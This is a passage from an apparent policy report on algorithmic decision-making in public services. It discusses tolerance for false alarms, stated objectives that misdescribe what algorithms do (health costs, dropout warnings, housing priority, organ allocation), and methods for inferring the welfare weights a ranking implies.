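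This suggests that tolerance for error can shift within a generation. But the question shows only which mistake people think is worse, and setting an algorithm's objective requires knowing how much worse. Someone who once thought a wrongful conviction 50 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and now thinks it five times as bad, would give the same answer as before, although the probability of guilt she would require to convict would have dropped from 98% to 83%.

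### Do repeated false alarms wear tolerance out?

Research on weather warnings gives some evidence of how people's tolerance for false alarms changes as they live with a system. About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, close to the share of wrong flags in the benefits example. Forecasters worry about a "cry wolf" effect, in which people who have heard too many false alarms ignore a real warning.

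Several studies have found that people respond less to warnings after false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used American records going back to 1986 and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false, after allowing for factors such as tornado strength. However, casualty records do not show whether people had ignored the warning.

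Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 households in 17 places within about a month of a tornado or tornado warning and asked what they had done. Where the local share of false alarms was 20 percentage points higher, the odds that a household had taken any protective action were about a third lower, after the team controlled for differences such as age and whether the family had an emergency plan.

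Residents did not seem to know how often their warnings were false. Asked to rate the frequency of false alarms from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although more than half of warnings were false in most of these areas. Their ratings did not predict whether they had acted. People may pick up habits from neighbours without keeping count of false alarms, or places with many false alarms may differ in some other way the researchers did not measure. Everyone in a county also has the same official false-alarm figure, so the finding is more a comparison of 17 places than of 804 separate cases. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution".

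An experiment can rule out differences between places as an explanation. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes one in which participants received advice on when to salt roads against ice. In one group, 29 of 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), and in another 38 of 56 were (68%). The second group trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions. The effect was moderate, and participants faced no danger comparable to a tornado.

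In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings, based on four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. Respondents guessed that 39% of their local warnings were false, but the true average was about 87%. The true local rate did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action. Those who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had acted, perhaps because people who take warnings seriously also notice more of the false ones.

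False alarms did not make these respondents angrier, either. They reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen next time. But 44% said it would make them more critical of future warnings, so many people evidently expected to react both ways.

This study was larger than Trainor and colleagues', but it was not well suited to detecting the effect. For about 30% of respondents, every recent tornado warning in their county had been false, and the average false alarm rate was so high that few people lived anywhere with reliable warnings. Respondents were also recalling behaviour that could have been years old, whereas Trainor and colleagues asked about a specific recent event. However, many earlier studies of hurricanes and floods also found no cry wolf effect. Repeated false alarms seem to reduce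 compliance in some circumstances, but not reliably enough for an agency to predict when the public will stop complying.

People can also be too quick to blame false alarms after a disaster. In October 2018, floods killed 15 people in the Aude region of southern France. An official said that residents had ignored the orange alert, the second-highest level, because forecasters used it so often. But according to *VigiFlood* (Adam, 2020), forecasters had issued only three earlier orange alerts for rain and floods in Aude that year.

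Adam surveyed people about such alerts in June 2019, before and after an exercise in which they played a forecaster who had to choose an alert level from uncertain evidence. Before the exercise, 17.65% said they were less vigilant after what they saw as a false alert, and 14.71% said they were never vigilant anyway. The share who said they would always be vigilant rose from 58.82% to 67.65% after the exercise.

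The result is plausible, since people may forgive errors more readily once they have seen how hard it is to avoid them, but the evidence is weak. Adam recruited participants through family and work contacts and received 80 answers. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of people only if 34 or 68 participants answered this question, so the rise amounts to three or six people. Participants also answered the same questions twice, minutes apart, and may have guessed which answer Adam hoped for.

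Cutting false alarms can also damage trust if it means missing more real events. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) linked both errors to lower trust in the US National Weather Service, and linked lower trust to weaker intentions to respond to future warnings. A benefits agency that raised its cut-off for flagging fraud after complaints might likewise be criticised for the fraud it then missed.

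### From storms to accusations

The gratitude that Lim and colleagues found is a poor guide to how someone wrongly suspected of fraud would feel about being flagged again. A person who hears a tornado warning can decide whether to act on it, loses perhaps an hour if she shelters, and benefits from sheltering if the tornado comes. A person wrongly suspected of fraud cannot ignore the agency's letter, may lose income while staff investigate, and would have gained nothing from a correct flag. She may feel relief when staff clear her, but the agency created the threat.

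False alarms about the weather also reach everyone in the area, while false accusations may fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose the agency runs its test every year and wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants each time. If the errors are independent, about 41% of honest claimants will be wrongly flagged at least once within five years. If the test makes the same mistakes every year, the same 10% will be flagged five times each and the other 90% will never be flagged. A survey of the whole population could then show steady tolerance even if the people who are flagged every year stop tolerating the errors.

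In child protection, the two errors harm different people. A false alarm puts an innocent family through an investigation, while a missed case leaves a child in danger. Parents who fear an investigation might choose a high cut-off for investigating, and doctors who treat injured children might choose a low one. Neither group would suffer both harms. They would disagree partly about whose suffering matters more, and evidence on tornado warnings cannot settle that question.

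The weather research probably applies better to an agency's staff. Like residents who hear sirens, caseworkers receive repeated alarms and decide how seriously to take each one. Lim and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded to alarms in proportion to how likely they thought the alarms were to be real. If caseworkers find that four flags in five are wrong, they may start to skim the files and miss some of the 24 faulty applications. The test would then be less useful, but its false alarms would still burden claimants.

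Whether people see an error as reasonable may matter for both hazard warnings and fraud checks. When Trainor and colleagues asked residents to define a false alarm, 41% described a justified warning about an event that did not happen, but 35% described an unjustified one. A claimant might more readily forgive a query about a payslip that looked wrong than an accusation that staff cannot explain. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023), a briefing on hazard warnings, advises agencies that openness can limit scepticism after false alarms. For a fraud check, that would mean publishing how many flags turned out to be wrong and telling each person why staff flagged them.

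To find out whether tolerance of false alarms is declining, an agency would have to survey the people it has flagged as well as the general public. It should explain what happens after a flag and give the error rate in two ways: 97 of 970 honest applicants are flagged, and 97 of 121 flags are wrong. If people accept the test when shown the first figure but reject it when shown the second, the agency does not yet have a number it can use in the formula.

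## Why can a stated objective misdescribe what an algorithm does?

Even when residents agree on an aim, a set of weights and a tolerance for false alarms, the finished algorithm may favour people whom the aim would not. The builders may misunderstand what their algorithm does or what effects it will have. They may use whatever data or rule is at hand without checking how far it departs from the aim. Or someone may know that the algorithm departs from the aim and hide it. Researchers can often measure the gap between the algorithm and the aim, but to establish concealment they also need evidence of what people knew. Better preference elicitation would close only some of these gaps.

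### Spending in place of need

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex health problems. This help is expensive, so they use algorithms to find the patients who need it most. Government agencies have developed similar tools. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. There, the algorithm automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores for extra help, and doctors considered the others in the top 45%.

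The algorithm's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it actually predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the coming year. It predicted cost about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, care went on to cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

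The two results are compatible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients have more trouble travelling to appointments or taking time off work, and that mistrust of doctors and doctors' biases also reduce the care Black patients receive. If two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other only $8,200 because she can't get to the clinic, a perfect forecast of spending would rank the first patient higher. A more accurate model would therefore not solve the problem. The developers had left race out of the data, but that did not prevent it.

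To estimate the size of the effect, the team ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three new models on the same kind of data, each with a different target:

| What the model predicts | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
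|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, though that group then accounted for less of the hospital's spending.

The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758.

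The doctors who reviewed the scores corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2%.

The choice of input data matters as well as the target, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines that choice in the same case. A model trained to predict spending gives weight to any input that helps predict it. If people who live near a clinic use it more, their addresses will raise their scores even if they are no sicker than anyone else.

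This gap arose mainly from convenience. Insurers already have spending records for every patient, and the industry judged such algorithms by how well they predicted costs. The manufacturer confirmed the researchers' findings and worked with them on a remedy, which is evidence against deliberate concealment. It also had a reason to predict costs, since saving money was one of the programme's goals, but in that case "health needs" was an incomplete description of the objective.

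A survey asking whether the sickest patients should come first would probably not have closed the gap. Most people would have said yes, but the developers could still have used spending to identify those patients. Elicitation would have helped if someone had shown people the three versions in the table and asked which patients should get the nurses.

### Good predictions without a clear benefit

The health programme also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most from extra care. Wisconsin made a similar assumption about school students. In 2012, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction launched a warning system that, according to the department's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, "will increase schools' chances of intervening early" to prevent students from dropping out. Each year, the system estimated how likely younger students were to graduate from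 high school on time and labelled them low, moderate or high risk. Counsellors used the labels to decide which students to look at first when a new group started high school.

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) checked the predictions for about 215,000 students. The system was good at sorting students by risk. Nearly 97% of the low-risk group graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and fewer than 70% of the high-risk group.

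To find out whether the warnings helped, the researchers compared students just above and below a cut-off. A student with an estimated 75.4% chance of graduating typically got the high-risk label, while one with a 75.6% chance got the moderate-risk label. Such students are almost identical, so a jump in the graduation rate at the cut-off would probably be due to the label. The researchers estimated that the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6.

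The result is therefore compatible with slight harm, no effect or a large benefit. It comes from 1,888 students near the cut-off, so it also provides little information about students at much greater risk. Perdomo and colleagues cite a federal trial of early warning systems in 73 schools, which found a small fall in chronic absence after a year but no improvement in the other outcomes measured.

Schools may not have known what to do with the warnings. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically collect data on how they responded. The department had recommended starting with high-risk students, but counsellors still needed some form of help to offer those students.

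Perdomo and colleagues argue that schools hardly needed individual scores. They trained one model on facts about schools and districts alone, and another on those facts plus each student's records. Of the 11% of students whom the first model put at highest risk, 68% graduated on time, compared with 61% for the second model. If extra help raised these students' chances of graduating by five percentage points, about 360 more students would graduate in a year group of 65,000, whichever model schools used.

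That conclusion depends on the help working equally well for everyone who is not already nearly certain to graduate. It might instead work best for students with particular problems, whom individual records could identify. The researchers acknowledge that a list based on schools also leaves out struggling students in successful schools.

The warnings also conflicted with another of the system's aims, improving graduation among disadvantaged groups. The scores underestimated most students' chances of graduating, especially those of White students. Among students with an actual graduation rate of 80%, White students had scores of around 35% and other students around 60%. Schools that worked strictly down the list would have reached the White students first, although both groups were equally likely to graduate.

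The main cause here was officials' mistaken assumption that finding the right students was the difficult part. There is no sign that they hid anything, since they gave the researchers their data and models. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the system in October 2023 while it explored tools to meet the current needs of staff and students.

A survey of residents' values could not have shown whether the warnings worked. Asking counsellors what help they had available would have been useful before building the system. Residents could still help choose between the two lists, because each favours different students. Boys made up nearly 63% of the high-risk group in the model using individual records but only 52.5% in the model based on schools.

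### When a priority becomes an exclusion

"Families first" describes the order in which people are offered homes, and its effect depends on how many homes there are. If there are enough for every family and half the single adults, the rule gives families an advantage, but if there are enough for only half the families, single adults get no homes at all.

Moon and Guha show how such an order can also separate groups that the rule never mentions. If an agency serves the categories in strict order and everyone within a category has the same chance, the share of a group that gets a home is

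G = (n₁P₁ + n₂P₂ + …) / N

where N is the size of the group, n₁ is how many of its members are in the top category, and P₁ is the chance of a home for anyone in that category. P is 1 in categories that the agency serves fully and 0 in those it never reaches. In the category where the homes run out, P is the number of homes left divided by the number of people in the category. The relative gap between groups A and B is

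ratio = G_A / G_B

Moon and Guha take the logarithm of this ratio, which gives the same size of gap whether someone is twice as likely or half as likely to get a home.

Suppose A and B each have 500 members. The top category contains 95 people from A and 5 from B, and everyone else is in the second category.

| Homes available | Share of A housed | Share of B housed | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
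|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 550 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 9 | 1.2 |
| 190 | 27.1% | 10.9% | 16.2 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 19% | 1% | 18 | 19 |
| 10 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 19 |

With ten homes, an official could truthfully say that the two groups' chances of getting one differ by less than two percentage points, even though people in A are 19 times as likely to get one as people in B.

Moon and Guha's formula supports a narrower claim than their conclusion that the relative gap can become arbitrarily large as resources shrink. Once there are too few homes for everyone in the top category, the number of homes cancels out of the ratio, which stays at 19 however many more homes disappear. If B had one member in the top category instead of five, the ratio would level off at 99. The ratio has no upper limit only because a group's share of the top category can be arbitrarily close to zero.

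In the homelessness example, refugee claimants had a 26% advantage when families came strictly first, but this is a difference of only about one percentage point. With 468 homes, 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of other people would get one. The shelter counts are real but the allocation rules are hypothetical, so the example does not show whom the city housed.

Fixed shares, which halved that advantage, would also narrow the gap between A and B. If ten homes were split 70/30 between the two categories, A would get eight and B two, and the ratio would fall from 19 to 4. But three of the ten homes would go to people in the second category while most of the top category was still waiting.

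An agency could create this gap while following its stated rule exactly, if it wrongly assumed that a priority chosen when homes were plentiful would have the same effect when they are scarce. Officials would be concealing the effect if they knew about the ratio and published only the gap in percentage points because it looked small.

Better elicitation could help more here than in Wisconsin, because the agency can calculate the consequences of each rule in advance. The question would have to include the number of homes and show who would get them under each rule, because asking only whether families should come before single adults would not reveal those consequences.

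### Different values for different organs

A single public body can also pursue different objectives under one stated aim. The federal Final Rule requires the US transplant network to allocate every type of organ fairly, but a separate committee develops the policy for each type. In *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024) reviewed 127 articles on the resulting systems and found that the systems rest on different ethical priorities.

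| Organ | Main basis for priority |
|---|---|
| Liver | Risk of dying without a transplant |
| Kidney | For the best fifth of donated kidneys, how long the recipient is likely to live afterwards |
| Lung | Urgency and survival equally, along with biology, access and distance |
| Heart | Mainly which treatments or devices the patient is using |

Suppose one patient will probably die within weeks without a transplant and would live only three years with one, while another can safely wait and would live 20 years after a transplant. If both needed a liver, the first would have priority, but if both needed a kidney and a top-quality one became available, the score would favour the second.

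The kidney formula also contains trade-offs that few patients would guess. A lower score means longer expected survival. For someone without diabetes, each year of age above 25 adds 0.047 points, and a previous organ transplant adds 0.398. A previous transplant therefore raises the score as much as being about eight and a half years older.

Different formulas can reflect consistent values. Dialysis can keep many kidney patients alive for years, and liver patients have no comparable treatment, so someone who wanted to prevent as many early deaths as possible could support both rules. But this does not explain why the network uses expected survival to match the best 20% of kidneys, rather than 10% or 40%. Dale and colleagues say this cut-off needs more careful evaluation.

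The heart rules are harder to reconcile with their stated aim of putting the sickest patients first. Priority depends largely on treatment, so a hospital may be able to move a patient up the list by choosing a different device. After the network introduced six priority levels in 2018, hospitals made much more use of balloon pumps and other short-term support, which bring higher priority. They used fewer long-term heart pumps, since patients who had these pumps and no complications had lost priority. Dale and colleagues attribute part of this shift to the new rules and consider the system vulnerable to manipulation.

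Dale and colleagues recommend separating the forecast of a patient's outcome from the decision about who should come first. For example, the current liver score gives women 1.33 extra points, partly because it relies on creatinine, a substance in the blood that tends to be lower in people with less muscle. Dale and colleagues could not tell whether the points correct an inaccurate forecast or compensate for women's poorer access to transplants. If the transplant network kept the forecast separate and added any fairness adjustment openly, people could debate the adjustment on its merits.

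A contested factor may also add almost nothing to a forecast's accuracy. The original index of kidney quality rated kidneys from Black donors as about 20% more likely to fail than otherwise similar kidneys. In one study, removing donor race reduced the index's accuracy from 0.640 to 0.639, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* adds a practical reason to keep social preferences separate from predictions, citing Cowgill and Stevenson. If designers build their social preferences into a prediction, decision-makers who do not share those preferences may ignore it altogether.

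The differences between organs probably come more from separate committees and a reliance on easily recorded facts, such as which device a patient has, than from any wish to mislead. The network could ask the same people about all four organs to learn whether they want different principles for each or the same one for all. But asking the public would not stop hospitals from adapting treatment to the rules, or procurement staff from offering lungs out of sequence.

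### Scores that redefine the problem

Officials may also come to define their aim by what the algorithm measures. Peru uses a household-targeting system, SISFOH, to assess poverty and decide who can receive social support. Cordella and Gualdi (2026), in *AI public value creation*, argue that the system has changed what the state is trying to achieve. Officials turn poverty into standard data and classes, and those classes become its working definition. Staff then have less room to respond to circumstances the classes do not cover.

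Cordella and Gualdi call the result "lock-in", because a definition built into databases and software is hard for the public or politicians to revise. This may have mattered during the pandemic, when Peru also used SISFOH to allocate emergency subsidies. A household that had just lost its income could need help urgently even if it had not looked poor when officials last collected its data.

Governments had to define poverty long before they had algorithms, and a paper form can be just as rigid as an algorithm. A single case study cannot show how often lock-in happens elsewhere. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, an article about Cordella and Gualdi's research, says the systems should remain open to scrutiny, revision and democratic challenge. Cordella and Gualdi do not conclude that governments should avoid AI.

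Wisconsin's warnings could have had a similar effect. Scoring each student makes dropping out look like a problem with individuals, but five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. About 70% of students in those five schools graduate on time, and raising that to the state average of 90% would reduce dropouts statewide by roughly 7%. Smaller classes or better buildings might help, but a counsellor deciding which student to see first can't choose them.

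Perdomo and colleagues say the main obstacle is finding help that reliably changes students' lives, rather than identifying who needs it. Districts with lower incomes and below-average graduation rates used the system more, and the study's evidence does not show that the scores led officials to neglect schools there.

Staff can also change a person's score to fit their own judgement. Moon, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services*, describe earlier research in which caseworkers who disagreed with a client's risk score sometimes reassessed the client to justify a match with a particular service. In the records, the score would then appear to have determined the match, even though it came from the caseworker's judgement. Anyone who later estimated the algorithm's implied weights from those records would partly be measuring the caseworkers' priorities.

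Of these cases, this one comes closest to concealment, although the caseworkers may have understood their clients' needs better than the questionnaire measured them. In Peru, the process seems to have begun as a convenience, because a government needs a standard way to compare millions of households. It would become concealment if officials presented the classes as neutral facts while knowing they had chosen what to leave out.

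If an agency asked residents only how to weight the data it already held, it could make lock-in worse by giving an incomplete definition of need more public backing. The agency should first ask residents what need means to them, and set a date for reviewing the definition.

### Must a public aim list every trade-off?

Officials can fairly reply that a public aim has to be short. Applicants can understand what a programme is for from "House the people in most danger first", and staff can take direction from it, but most readers would learn very little from a page of coefficients. People can also support that aim while disagreeing about the weights behind it. Agencies might put off useful corrections if every adjustment to a weight required a new public aim.

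This is a good defence when the short aim and the full rule favour mostly the same people and the details are public. Allegheny County meets the second condition by publishing the outcomes and weights in its housing score. It meets the first less well because its stated aim includes benefit, but its score mainly predicts danger.

An agency's short description of an algorithm can leave out details, but it should still name the right quantity. The health algorithm's objective could have been stated briefly and accurately as "find the patients who will cost the most" instead of "find the sickest patients". Wisconsin could have said that its system ranked students by their risk of not graduating on time, without suggesting that the ranking itself would prevent dropout.

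The defence also fails when the missing detail decides whether a whole group has any chance. If a city has too few homes for its families, "families first" means that single adults will not get one. They need to know this so that they can look for help elsewhere or object to the rule, and one more sentence in the stated objective would be enough to tell them.

An agency could test whether a stated aim describes its algorithm by filling the same 1,000 places twice, once using the algorithm and once using the best direct measure of the aim. If 950 people appeared on both lists, the stated aim would usually be a fair summary. If only 600 did, the agency should change either the aim or the algorithm. Even with 950 matches, it should check which 50 people the algorithm passed over, because the aim would still mislead if they all belonged to the same small group.

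## How can the values an algorithm actually serves be worked out?

Filling the same 1,000 places twice can show that an algorithm departs from its stated aim, but not which aim would explain its choices. To find that aim, researchers work backwards from a ranking to the objective it implies. They can estimate how much each criterion counts in the ranking. If they also know how much each person gains from the resource, they can estimate whose gains count most.

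### Inferring weights from a ranking

The old US rules for allocating donor lungs placed candidates in a sequence of categories (36 for adult donors' lungs) and ranked them by medical priority within each category, without any overall weights. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) looked for the points formula that most closely reproduced the resulting lists. Revealed preference analysis usually starts from human decisions, but here it started from lists that a computer produced by following fixed rules.

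The team used 6,466 lists from 2018, which ranked 402 candidates on average. The formula they arrived at was

V = 0.040 × LAS − 1.601 × child − 0.007 × distance + 1.008 × blood type

LAS is the lung allocation score, which ran from 0 to 100 and measured medical priority. "Child" is 1 for candidates under 12 and 0 for others. "Distance" is the number of nautical miles between the donor's hospital and the candidate's. "Blood type" is 1 if the candidate's type is identical to the donor's and −1 otherwise.

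To find these coefficients, the researchers used a rank-ordered logit, which extends the logit model from a choice between two cases to a whole list. It treats the list as a series of choices: the top candidate from everyone, the second from everyone left, and so on. For three candidates, the probability of the order A, B, C is

P = e^V_A / (e^V_A + e^V_B + e^V_C) × e^V_B / (e^V_B + e^V_C)

If their scores are 2, 1 and 0, this is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 49%.

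The ratios of the coefficients show how much of one factor equals a given amount of another. An extra 25 points of medical priority raise V by 1 (25 × 0.040), as much as being 143 nautical miles closer (1 / 0.007). An identical blood type adds as much as being 288 miles closer. The coefficients also explain the one-mile figure that UNOS staff gave the lung committee. Under the old formula, one day less to live without a transplant added 0.18 points of medical priority, which is equivalent to about one mile (0.18 × 0.040 / 0.007).

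Stewart and colleagues then ranked the candidates on 2,359 of the lists by the formula and compared the results with the lists' own order. The average Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.80, so about nine in ten pairs of candidates were in the same order. The formula describes the lists well overall, but tau is a poor guide to agreement in the top places, which matter most to patients. On a list of 402, moving someone from 40th place to first changes the order of only 39 of about 80,000 pairs.

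In the researchers' example of such a change, one candidate has an LAS of 50 and is 200 miles away, while another has an LAS of 90 and is 251 miles away. The old rules put the first candidate ahead because the second was just outside the 250-mile zone. The formula reverses the order, giving them scores of 1.608 and 2.851.

No points formula of this kind could reproduce the zones exactly, because distance made no difference within a zone and no amount of medical need could outweigh it between zones. The coefficient of 0.007 blends these two extremes, so a patient who used the 143-mile exchange rate to work out her own place on a list would usually get it wrong.

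### How the weight on distance depends on the range

The transplant network used this analysis as a baseline for designing the new score, and kept the formula in reserve in case the community could not agree on anything more ambitious. Alcorn's report on the 2020 public exercise sets the implied weights beside the ones participants had asked for:

| Criterion | Implied by the old rules | Community, 2020 |
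|---|---|---|
| Distance or placement efficiency | 81% | 10% |
| Medical urgency | 7% | 18% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% |
| Candidate biology | 5% | 18% |
| Age | 4% | 22% |
| Prior living donor | – | 11% |

In UNOS's *Building a new, more flexible system for organ allocation*, Alcorn recalls that many people were shocked by the weight given to distance. They had known geography mattered, but nobody had quantified how much before.

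To get the 81%, the analysts multiplied each coefficient by the range of its criterion, as in a discrete choice experiment. The longest distance in the data was 4,415 nautical miles, so distance could change a candidate's V by 30.9. Medical priority could change it by 3.8, blood type by 2.0 and age by 1.6. Distance therefore accounted for 30.9 of the total of 38.4.

Hardly any surgeon would accept lungs from 4,415 miles away, as a footnote in Alcorn's report acknowledges. With the same coefficients and a shorter range, the weight on distance is much lower:

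| Longest distance considered (nautical miles) | Weight on distance |
|---|---|
| 4,415 | 81% |
| 1,000 | 48% |
| 500 | 32% |
| 250 | 19% |
| 119 | 10% |

The footnote also says that distance would still outweigh every other factor at less extreme ranges. If medical priority counts as a single factor, that is true only for ranges above about 550 miles.

The old rules give distance the community's 10% weight only if the longest distance is about 119 miles. Participants in 2020 were not given a range, so we can't tell which row of the table is the right comparison. The old rules probably gave distance more weight than participants wanted, since even a 500-mile range gives 32%, but the size of the gap is much less certain than "81% against 10%" implies.

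Two other rows in the comparison are misleading. The 4% for age measures a disadvantage for children, because the old rules offered adult donors' lungs to older candidates before under-12s at the same distance. (The old rules favoured children when the donor was under 18.) Participants wanted age to count in children's favour, so their percentage measures an advantage. The 5% for biology measures the advantage of having the same blood type as the donor, whereas the community's 18% was for helping people who are hard to match.

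A published formula can mislead in the same way. In May 2026, the network raised the weight on distance from 10% to 15%, but the effect of distance over the first 1,000 miles quadrupled. OPTN's policy paper gives the old and new formulas, so anyone can calculate this. A candidate 1,000 miles from the donor hospital used to score about 2.8 points less than one right beside it, and now scores 11.25 points less. That difference is enough to offset a gap of 48% of the urgency scale, up from 11%.

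The scale runs to about 5,200 miles, according to HRSA's *Guide to calculating lung composite allocation score*. Under the old formulas, candidates lost most of their distance points beyond 1,000 miles, where few lungs would be sent. Now they lose three-quarters of them within the first 1,000 miles. Directors of lung programmes in California and Washington objected to this steeper scale and to the higher weight in a public comment to OPTN.

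Sinha criticised the change in May but partly withdrew that criticism in a second comment in June. Sinha now thought the higher weight on distance might do good, and that shrinking the other weights in proportion mattered little because they kept the same ratios to one another. That is true when two candidates are equally far from the donor, but if their distances differ, the change in the distance scale can matter more than the change in the weights.

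### Separating favour from benefit

Stewart and colleagues' method shows which candidates a rule puts first, but not why. A cash programme that gives priority to poor families might give their welfare more weight than other people's. Or it might weight everyone's welfare equally and give priority to poor families because the money helps them more. It could even give their welfare less weight, if the money helps them so much more that they still come first.

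In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) develop a method for telling these cases apart. They first estimate how much each household gains, then look for the welfare weights that would best justify the ranking. A welfare weight is how much a given gain counts when it goes to one household instead of another.

Suppose a household from group A would gain 20 units of well-being from a grant, a household from group B would gain 10, and the programme ranks the household from A higher. For this to be the best order, group A's welfare weight must be more than half of group B's. Suppose that in another pair the household from A would gain 12 and the household from B would gain 10, but the programme ranks the household from B higher. For this to be the best order, A's weight must be less than 83% of B's. The two rankings therefore make sense together only if gains to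 group A count for less than equal gains to group B, even though the household from A ranked higher in one pair.

With thousands of households and several outcomes, the researchers use the formula

value of helping a household = w × (a + b₁ × effect₁ + b₂ × effect₂ + …)

where w is the household's welfare weight, each effect is the estimated change in one outcome, and each b is how much that outcome counts. The constant a is the value of giving the household the grant regardless of the measured effects. The researchers put this value in place of V in a rank-ordered logit, and a computer finds the weights that make the observed ranking most likely.

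### Mexico's PROGRESA

PROGRESA began in 1997 and paid poor families an average of 197 pesos a month, then worth about $20. Officials ranked households within poor villages by a poverty score. The government introduced the programme in 320 randomly chosen villages in 1998 and in another 186 in 2000, so researchers could compare similar families with and without the money.

Björkegren and colleagues estimate that the programme raised consumption by about 16% on average and reduced young children's sick days slightly. It had little effect on school absences. The gains varied between families, and consumption rose more in indigenous households than in others.

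The team then analysed the ranking of 7,767 households with children. In the table, a positive number means a characteristic raises a household's priority or welfare weight, a negative number means it lowers it, and 0 means it makes no difference. The figures are logarithms, so −0.17 means about 16% less and 0.10 means about 11% more.

| Characteristic | Priority in the 1999 ranking | Implied welfare weight, 1999 | Residents' stated weight, 2023 |
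|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | 0.61 | −0.17 | 0.07 |
| Income (log) | −0.24 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Each extra household member | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Each extra year of age of household head | −0.02 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Household head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 | −0.07 |

Indigenous households ranked much higher than similar non-Indigenous households, but they also gained more from the money. After accounting for this, their implied welfare weight is slightly below that of other households, so the higher ranking does not appear to reflect favouritism. The implied weights on other characteristics changed less, and the ranking is still consistent with giving extra weight to poor, large and less educated households.

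The weights on outcomes are harder to interpret because parents chose how to spend the money. The weight on an outcome therefore measures only how far the programme's implied value for it differs from the parents' own. About 55% of the programme's implied value came from giving families the money at all, 45% from higher consumption, and less than 1% from health and schooling. Official documents had emphasised children's health and education. The programme may have departed from that aim, but a weight near zero on health would also fit a government that cared about children's health exactly as much as their parents did.

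By the same reasoning, the large weight on consumption implies that the programme valued consumption more than the families did, which economists call paternalism. Probably no one intended this. The poverty score's designers classified households as poor or not poor by income, then looked for the combination of characteristics that best predicted the classification. They were trying to identify poor families, and the procedure did not require them to decide whether parents were spending too little.

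Björkegren and colleagues describe how such a result could arise by accident. Suppose officials care only about need, and the neediest families are also the ones that would spend most of a grant on food. If the data do not fully capture need, the ranking will look as though officials valued the extra food.

For comparison, the researchers surveyed 429 Mexican residents in 2023. Participants divided money between imaginary households and said how much society should value children's health and schooling. The researchers describe residents' welfare weights as similar to the programme's, which is generous. Both sets of weights go in the same direction for income, household size and education. But the programme's ranking implies that a gain counts for about half as much if the head of the household finished middle school, while residents would count it only about 6% less. Residents also gave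 children's health more weight than the ranking implied.

### When several sets of values fit

The finding about indigenous households depends on how the analysts measure consumption. The main analysis uses logarithms, so a family that goes from 100 pesos to 120 gains as much as one that goes from 200 to 240. If the analysts count pesos instead, the second family gains twice as much, and the implied weight on indigenous households becomes positive. It also becomes positive, though barely, when they use only the list of eligible families instead of the full ranking. Eligibility is arguably the decision that mattered most, since eligible families received nearly identical payments. In all these versions, larger gains explain much of indigenous households' priority, but it remains uncertain whether the programme also slightly favoured or disfavoured them.

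Residents' views on indigenous households also changed between surveys. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022), an earlier version of the study, used answers from 315 residents in 2021. They gave indigenous households slightly less weight than others, although the difference could easily have been chance. Residents in the 2023 survey gave them slightly more. An auditor would therefore have found a conflict between the programme and the public over indigenous households using the 2023 survey, but no clear conflict using the 2021 one.

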